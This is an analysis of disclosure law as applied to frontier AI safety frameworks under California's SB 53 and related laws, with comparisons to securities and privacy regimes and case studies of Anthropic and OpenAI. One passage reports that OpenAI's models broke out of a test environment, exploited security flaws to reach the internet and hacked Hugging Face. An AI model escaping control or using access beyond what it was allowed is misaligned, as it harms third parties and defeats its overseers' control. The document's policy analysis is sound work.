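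The evidence for plain-language rules is weaker, because it rests on a comparison of filings before and after 1998 and concerns style more than substance. The 2020 rules on length and layout rank last because their results, though easy to count, don't show that the rules worked. The SEC's shift toward principles in 2026 can't be ranked yet, since companies have not written anything under the new rules.

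## What the frontier AI framework laws require and punish

The SEC's rules require companies to describe their risks. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish frameworks and also to follow them.

### Who must publish a framework

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework.

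The framework must address catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

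### What the framework must describe

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

- adopting national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether its models reach them
- applying safeguards based on the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
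- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

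Developers have a lot of freedom in how they meet the requirements. For example, they must explain how they set thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to include numbers. The Legislature called for "standardized" and "objective" reporting in the law's opening findings, but it prescribed no format for the framework.

The law requires more concrete information when a developer releases a model. Every frontier developer must then publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A large developer whose framework promises only "appropriate testing" must therefore still give some account of the tests it ran.

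Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company with a real secret can therefore redact it instead of writing vaguely. Unlike vague wording, a redaction shows readers that something is missing and preserves text that the state might later obtain.

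The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may be more candid in reports that competitors and journalists can't read, but outsiders also can't compare those reports with the published framework.

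### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 creates two separate liabilities, the first of which is for the content of a developer's statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These bans cover statements anywhere, including interviews and blog posts. A developer isn't liable for a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time.

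The second is an adherence duty, a legal duty to follow one's own published document. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days before release.

| What the developer does | Misleading statement? | Failure to follow the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model after 20 days because the laboratory has closed | No, if the original promise was honest and reasonable | Yes |
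| Does the same, then announces that it completed all 30 days | Yes, unless it reasonably believed this | Yes |
| Completes the tests but knowingly says that the model passed when it failed | Yes | No, as far as this promise is concerned |
| First publishes a new framework promising 15 days, with a reason, then tests for 20 | No | No |

The good-faith exemption applies only to liability for false statements. The penalty for failing to follow a framework also has no materiality test, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation. An honest developer that makes a precise promise is therefore at greater risk from the duty to follow its framework than from the ban on false statements. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the Attorney General would have trouble proving that 20 days broke that promise.

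The developer can also escape a precise promise by changing it, as in the last row. The law requires a justification for the change but doesn't explicitly require a good one. It's also unclear whether the law allows a developer to release a model under a weaker rule and publish that rule up to 30 days later.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million during drafting. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that breaks the same promise for five models may not know whether it faces one fine or five. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer faces no fine under it for a misleading statement.

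Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can report violations to the Attorney General and sue if the company retaliates against them. They matter to enforcement because, unlike outside readers, they may know whether the company really tested the model for 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and give reasons for them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

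In its review of the three state laws, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes Illinois's SB 315 as another law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* says California's law inspired those in New York and Illinois.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires a safety and security framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a signatory must assess the framework at least every 12 months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the text changed.

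The obligations on these developers began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine them on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The AI Office receives the framework itself, but the public may get only a summary, so a developer can be more specific with the regulator than with the public. Anyone measuring only the published text would miss this difference.

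### Two frameworks at Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Anthropic said the framework would meet its legal duties, and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

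The adherence duty may apply to the voluntary policy as well, although a company that separates its documents in this way presumably expects it to apply only to the compliance document. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could fit that description. No court has ruled on the question. The ban on misleading statements covers the voluntary policy in any case.

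In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it dropped the commitment to pause development from its voluntary policy. Anthropic explained its new approach in an earlier 2026 text of the policy. It set out a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards it believed the whole industry should adopt at each one, alongside the safeguards it planned for itself. The table can be as specific as the old commitments were, but one company can't break a recommendation made to a whole industry.

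Zhu found that the February revision moved Anthropic's security-audit commitments in the other direction, from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. The compliance framework is now the more specific of the two on security audits, but Anthropic didn't mention the move in its account of the revision.

Anthropic also handles revisions to the two documents differently. In its compliance framework, it commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. For five of the seven revisions to its voluntary policy, it has done more and published a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it didn't do this for the February revision, which was the largest. The compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the company's account of its changes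 against the old text.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, and refers readers there for details of how it makes release decisions.

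The newer document describes dangerous capabilities in much the same way as the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches its top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which closely follows the "critical" level in the 2025 version.

The two documents differ more on what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The Preparedness Framework called for particular safeguards against misbehavior by the model once its cybersecurity risk was high, and the Midas Project's February complaint concerned this passage. In the compliance document, OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to the model. It makes one firm commitment, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

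The section on outside experts is vaguer still. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties. OpenAI describes its plans in three sentences, all of which use "may". It "may solicit and obtain input", the input "may include" independent evaluations, and it "may also rely on" published research. A company that never consulted third parties could use the same sentences.

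OpenAI published this document three months after the watchdog used a precise passage of the older one against the company, as critics of content liability would predict. But OpenAI began weakening its language on outside experts before SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to Zhu, the first version of the Preparedness Framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version, from April 2025, kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation.

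Some similarities between companies' documents may also come from shared templates. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a template based on the European code, with example language. The template and OpenAI's document use the same four categories: cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If more companies adopt this structure, their frameworks will look more alike, whether or not they become less specific.

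### The complaints against OpenAI

In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defense relied on unclear wording in its rules, which it tried to clarify in the safety report released with the model. The defense also depended on whether the model could operate independently for long periods. Nolan reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

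The group made a broader complaint in September, alleging at least three violations that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its compliance framework sets out a tier system. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four categories in the compliance framework.

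In its reported reply, which didn't rely on ambiguity this time, OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The wording of the compliance framework could still help OpenAI if the case went to court. The framework commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and includes no tiers for harmful manipulation. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of each assessment conducted under the framework and of its results. OpenAI would have to explain either why the published summaries omitted tiers it had assigned, or why assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row.

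California had apparently announced no enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law has been in force for less than a year, and an investigation could be under way in private. There have also been few external compliance assessments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes partly to scarce public information and the lack of standard audits.

### How frameworks have changed over time

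No one appears to have scored successive versions of the frameworks for specificity, as researchers have done with annual reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares companies at one point in time. Zhu comes closest to studying drift. His dataset contains every retrievable version of 12 developers' safety policies, and he traced what happened to each commitment across 12 pairs of successive versions.

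A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Among commitments that appeared in the older version and changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and about a quarter became stronger. These percentages leave out 173 new commitments, a third of which came from a single revision by Meta, so they don't mean that the frameworks as a whole shrank.

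A weaker commitment can be just as specific, as "We will test for 15 days" would be if it replaced "We will test for 30 days". But some companies did remove figures, and Zhu found that this happened repeatedly in thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the next version, but that version had only "historical rates".

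Zhu's main measure is how much of this change companies disclosed. For each pair of versions:

- strict silent revision rate = (changes not identified + changes only partly identified) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = changes not identified ÷ all material changes

A company partly identifies a change if it names the type of commitment but not how that commitment changed. Across the eight pairs for which the company published an account but no complete markup, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392). By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

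The study also allows a rough comparison of revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Weakening made up 78% of the traced changes in revisions completed before that date and 72% in later ones. The share should have risen if fear of the law had caused the weakening. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2026 revisions strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

But this is weak evidence about the law. The later group contains only six revisions, and companies could have started preparing in 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill. Zhu also studied companies' main safety policies, which at Anthropic and OpenAI are now the voluntary ones, so the results are of little use for judging the documents those companies wrote to satisfy the law. And Zhu was the only human coder, working with AI models whose ratings sometimes differed from his on whether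 a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

### Proposals to change the laws

Pressure to strengthen SB 53 grew after an incident the law didn't cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, exploited security flaws to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

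OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a planned rewrite of the company's Preparedness Framework and new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. The next version of the framework will show whether OpenAI responds to a real failure with more precise commitments or looser ones.

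Anthropic has also changed its position. In December 2025 it wanted a federal transparency law with "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026 it was proposing mandatory testing for catastrophic risks and a government agency with authority to act on the results. It also argued that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its proposal.

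Zhu proposes a smaller change that bears directly on boilerplate drift. Developers would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. California now requires companies to explain why a framework changed, and they can answer with a general statement about learning from experience. Under Zhu's proposal, they couldn't use that statement to hide the removal of "2x" from a threshold. The duty wouldn't stop companies from writing vaguely, but it would let readers see when they did.

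The recommendations California's governor announced in November 2026 go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. California has already passed two laws that could support the testing. SB 813 creates a system for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

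Baseline standards would make a developer's choice of words matter less. Under SB 53, a developer that promises less has less to comply with, but it couldn't lower a standard set by the state. If the state required 30 days of outside testing, the Attorney General could enforce that rule even against a company whose framework promised only "appropriate" tests. State officials would have to decide whether 30 days was the right number and revise it as the technology changed. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so that decision would fall to his successor and the Legislature.

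## Which features the AI laws share with the older regimes

SB 53 combines features that the older regimes mostly have separately. Like the GDPR, it lists topics that a company must cover. Like US securities law, it bans misleading statements, and like the FTC's rule against deception, it lets a government lawyer act when a company breaks its commitments. No single precedent fits frontier AI frameworks, so it makes more sense to look for the closest match to each feature.

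The table's privacy column covers only the FTC's rule. The GDPR also prescribes contents, penalizes unclear writing and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The climate column covers voluntary pledges in US annual reports.

| Feature | Forecasts (US) | Risk factors (US) | Privacy policies (FTC) | Governance statements (UK) | Climate pledges (US) | AI frameworks (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
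| Who writes the text | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Developer |
| Prescribed contents | None | Material risks, but no list | Few | Departures from the code, with reasons | None | Ten topics |
| What the law punishes | Misleading statements | Misleading statements; the SEC can also punish omissions | Misleading statements and broken promises | Hidden or unexplained departures | Misleading statements | Misleading statements and failure to follow the framework |
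| Good-faith protection | Strong | Investors must prove at least recklessness | None | Little need, since the code allows departures | Strong for future plans | For statements, but not for failure to follow the framework |
| Who can sue | Investors and the SEC | Investors and the SEC | The FTC | Regulators, but shareholders judge the reasons | Investors and the SEC | California's Attorney General |
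| Penalty relative to company size | Can be large | Can be large | Usually no fine at first, but can be large later | Usually none | Can be large | At most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation |
| Do readers punish vagueness? | Sometimes | Less since 2008 | Rarely | Rarely | Some investor groups do | Researchers and watchdogs criticize it |
| Companies to copy from | Thousands | Thousands | Tens of thousands | Hundreds | Thousands | About a dozen |
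| Updates | With each forecast | Yearly, and quarterly after material changes | No fixed schedule | Yearly | No fixed schedule | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Confidential detail for a regulator | On request | On request | In an investigation | Little | On request | Regular risk summaries and incident reports |

### Warnings and promises

A risk factor describes something that might happen to a company. A framework also says what the developer will do, and under SB 53's adherence duty, failing to do it is a violation. This is the most important difference because it reverses the legal effect of adding detail. A detailed warning in an annual report can protect a company by helping to shield its forecasts from liability, but a detailed promise in a framework only adds a commitment that the developer can break.

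The most encouraging evidence from securities law applies poorly to SB 53. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies facing more lawsuits published more warnings and updated them more, but the safe harbor rewarded those companies for good warnings, and SB 53 has no similar reward for good commitments.

Privacy cases over broken promises are a closer match, such as the one against Toysmart, which had promised never to share customers' data. Companies later avoided such absolute promises, and privacy policies became vaguer over two decades. If frameworks follow the same pattern, developers will replace "will" with "may" and numbers with adjectives. But no study has shown that FTC enforcement made privacy policies vaguer.

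The privacy cases also differ from SB 53 in two important ways. Under the FTC's rule, a company can often avoid a subject altogether, whereas SB 53 requires a large AI developer to say something about all ten topics. And a store can keep a promise not to sell its customer list by doing nothing, but a developer that promises a safeguard for models that reach a certain ability may find, as OpenAI did with long-range autonomy, that it has no definitive way to measure that ability. Developers therefore have a better excuse than Toysmart for vague wording where the science is unsettled, but not on matters they control, such as who may copy a model's weights.

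### One commitment under four sets of rules

Suppose that a publicly traded AI developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework in January:

> We will keep the weights of every unreleased model on computers with no internet connection.

> We will take appropriate measures to protect the weights of unreleased models.

The developer means what it writes. But in May its engineers put one model's weights on a connected server for three weeks to speed up a test, and nobody steals them.

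| Rules | If it published the precise sentence | If it published the vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law, Rule 10b-5(b) | No case over the honest January promise, but a possible one if the company knowingly repeats it in June | Almost no case |
| FTC rule against deception | Possible case, if the promise was likely to affect customers' choices | Possible case, if the FTC reads "appropriate" as "reasonable" and the server fell short |
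| Comply-or-explain, if a code recommended offline storage | No violation if the company reports the three weeks and gives its reasons | Same |
| SB 53 | Violation in May | Violation only if the Attorney General can prove that the server was not "appropriate" |

Investors would find it hard to win a lawsuit even over the precise sentence. They must prove that the company made a materially false or half-true statement at least recklessly, that the statement was connected to their trading, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. If nobody steals the weights and the share price doesn't move, investors have lost nothing. The FTC doesn't need to prove a loss, but it generally can't fine a first offender.

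SB 53 is the only one of the four under which the developer breaks the law just by moving the weights, so the difference between the two sentences is greatest there, although the maximum fine is small. Under comply-or-explain, the company's own wording hardly matters, because the code supplies the standard and the company must report the departure either way.

A developer could build a similar arrangement into its framework by promising offline storage "unless our head of security approves an exception, which we will publish with reasons within 30 days". SB 53 doesn't obviously rule this out, and the promise would still be precise enough to check. The UK's experience suggests that the reasons would often be poor, but readers would at least learn about the exception.

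### Topics, penalties and readers

The GDPR is the closest precedent for the list of ten topics. German companies disclosed much more in their privacy policies after it took effect, but the policies didn't become clearer, probably because regulators can check topics more easily than clarity. This suggests that AI frameworks will mention every topic but treat some of them thinly. However, California has far less to review than the German authorities, who had to watch tens of thousands of companies. One official could read a dozen frameworks in a few weeks.

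Many frameworks were thin before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some developers may have been preparing for the law by then, and a low score can mean that a framework omits something rather than describing it vaguely. Even so, critics can't attribute all of today's vagueness to the new penalties.

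The good-faith exemption resembles the SEC's 1979 rule on forecasts, whose main weakness was that companies still had to pay for discovery. This matters less in California, where only the Attorney General can sue, so private law firms can't profit from weak cases. The exemption may encourage developers to publish honest risk estimates, just as technology and drug companies published more forecasts after 1995. But because it doesn't cover broken commitments, developers could become more guarded about what they say they will do, even as they write more candidly about risks in the same framework.

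Small penalties make fear of liability a less convincing explanation for boilerplate, but they also give developers less reason to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore weakly enforced laws on disclosing training data if compliance would expose them to more serious copyright or privacy claims. For the same reason, a developer could leave out of its framework a fact that might help investors or injured people sue. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that larger fines can make harm to the public a financial risk for the company, which it must then disclose to investors. They point to the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, which can fine online services up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

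Companies copied each other's Covid-19 warnings, and AI developers could do the same with their frameworks, but there are only a dozen major frameworks, so copied passages would be easy to spot. Shared templates may still give frameworks the same structure. The bank privacy form shows that this doesn't have to make the text less informative if each company must fill in its own answers.

The closest precedent for updates is the safe harbor, under which a company can lose protection by reusing an outdated warning. An outdated promise is riskier for the developer under SB 53 because the developer may already be breaking it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to revise their frameworks, though not necessarily to strengthen them. Outsiders could easily miss a revision. Zhu found nine cases in which developers changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. SB 53 leaves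 developers to judge whether a change is material enough to publish.

Companies under pressure from organized investors made clearer climate pledges, which suggests that attentive readers can make disclosures clearer. AI developers also have attentive readers, but they don't always reward precision. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might have crossed red lines in its own framework. Researchers might give a developer with no clear red lines a low grade, but that developer would avoid this kind of coverage.

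The evidence on risk factors also comes from filings written for investors, whereas SB 53 addresses deaths, injuries and damage, no matter who suffers them. A share price can't show whether a framework gave the public useful information about those dangers, and a private developer has no publicly traded shares.

### The Cruise ruling and legal advice

Lawyers are already advising AI companies on their wording. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn that courts may compare the documents AI laws require with what a company tells investors and customers. They recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition in a law or industry standard. They also tell companies to look for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn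 a general message into a testable claim.

Their main example is Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued, arguing among other things that GM and Cruise had exaggerated what the cars could do. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and said they had "Level 4" autonomy, a term from a technical standard.

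In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), Judge Shalina Kumar treated the descriptions "fully driverless" and "Level 4" differently. She held that investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean that nobody sat in the car ready to take over, which was true. But under the standard, a Level 4 system must do all of the driving within its operating conditions and bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote workers took over some driving tasks 2–4% of the time and that cars often got stranded in traffic, which was enough to challenge the truth of the "Level 4" claim.

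The ruling only partly supports the advice to use plain language. Kumar accepted the harmless reading of "fully driverless" largely because GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained what they meant. She also found that investors had adequately challenged a statement that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", even though that phrase is not technical. The defendants had not defended that phrase separately. A company may therefore be safer defining its terms and checking that they are true than merely avoiding jargon.

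Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Kumar later released GM and its executives from the suit. That decision depended on who had made the remaining statements, and it did not reduce the legal risk of using technical terms.

Two other cases support different advice. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes how the software company GitLab won a dismissal partly because it had used phrases such as "we believe". Tesla benefited from precision. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that people could drive more safely with the help of Tesla's technology, but not that the technology was safer than a human driver. The Ninth Circuit relied on that distinction when it ruled for the company. The January article predicts that companies may move toward broader descriptions, which it calls "an unfortunate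 but foreseeable trend".

The June advice concerns public statements, not the text of frameworks. Pao, Brien and Quinn expect documents written to satisfy AI laws to be more specific. If companies follow this advice, a developer could keep its framework detailed while its executives become vaguer in interviews.

But SB 53 makes frameworks more likely to use the kind of term that caused trouble for Cruise. The first of its ten topics is how a developer adopts national, international and industry standards. If a framework adopts a standard that defines "independent evaluation", the Attorney General can compare the developer's tests with that definition. A careful lawyer might therefore prefer to say that the framework is "informed by" a standard rather than that it "complies with" one.

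### Reasons to be precise anyway

Confidential reports can make vague public text risky. California and New York require large developers to send officials summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Pao, Brien and Quinn describe a new Connecticut law that requires regular reports to the company's directors. Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes only the sentence about "appropriate measures" but reports in its confidential summary that testers broke into the server in an hour. The public sentence could then be a half-truth, and the summary would help show that the developer knew.

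In a similar case, Cruise publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what really happened. According to the Cooley lawyers, the court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough to support claims of both falsity and intent. This precedent is stronger for accidents than for safety plans, because an accident report states facts that can contradict a public account, while a summary of risk assessments may be as vague as the framework.

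Outside evaluators could also encourage precise commitments. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares them to accounting firms that check both safety procedures and compliance with the law. An evaluator can check whether a server has an internet connection much more easily than whether its protection is "appropriate", so a developer that wants a clean report has some reason to write commitments the evaluator can confirm.

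Under the UK governance code, auditors raised no concerns about even the poorest explanations, because they only had to check whether companies had disclosed certain departures from it. AI evaluators could likewise approve a vague framework if their job is only to confirm that the developer followed it. Lawmakers haven't settled what the job should be, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that they are still learning about the job's pitfalls.

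### What disclosure law suggests for AI policy

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending securities disclosure to cover AI more fully. It analyzes 7,856 AI-related filings of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and licensing, and few mentioned safety problems. Of the filings that a language model could classify, about two-thirds were positive in tone.

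One proposal calls for SEC guidance with concrete examples, a section on AI in every annual report, and a new 8-K item for serious AI incidents. It also calls for tighter limits on how much money a company can raise while staying private, because OpenAI and Anthropic were then outside the SEC's regular reporting rules. The proposal is modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

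The proposal for incident reports is more convincing than the one for guidance. Strauss and colleagues praise the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance as a practical roadmap, but after companies received it, warnings about cyberattacks predicted later breaches less well. A company can add a warning just in case, but it can only report incidents that have happened. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research that found fewer injuries at US mines once the companies running them had to report their safety records to investors.

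Strauss and colleagues would require companies to report an incident only if it meaningfully affected the business. That rule would cover an AI system that misprices loans, but might miss one that seriously injures people at little cost to the company. SB 53's definitions have a different gap, since they did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The two kinds of reporting could complement each other.

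Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* argues that disclosure changes conduct only when a law adds enforcement and performance standards. It points out that SB 53 neither defines an adequate risk assessment nor bans the release of a model that fails one. It also objects that injured people can't sue under the law and that the Attorney General has many other priorities.

This critique underrates the adherence duty, which it omits from its list of the law's principal obligations. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a test, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable. But the objection still applies to developers that promise less, and they face less legal risk than more ambitious ones. One answer, proposed in ARI (2026), is for the federal government to set minimum standards for the published frameworks and arrange independent checks. AEI prefers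 to start with mandated transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends letting companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but calls for government bodies to verify the companies' claims. It also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

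The Carnegie report's reasoning supports precise wording for commitments that outsiders will verify, since "appropriate testing" gives an official little to check and later lawmakers little to learn from. That reasoning doesn't require a number for every threshold. A developer that can't yet measure a danger could say so, describe the substitute test it uses and give a date for reviewing it. An official could check each of those statements even while the science is unsettled.
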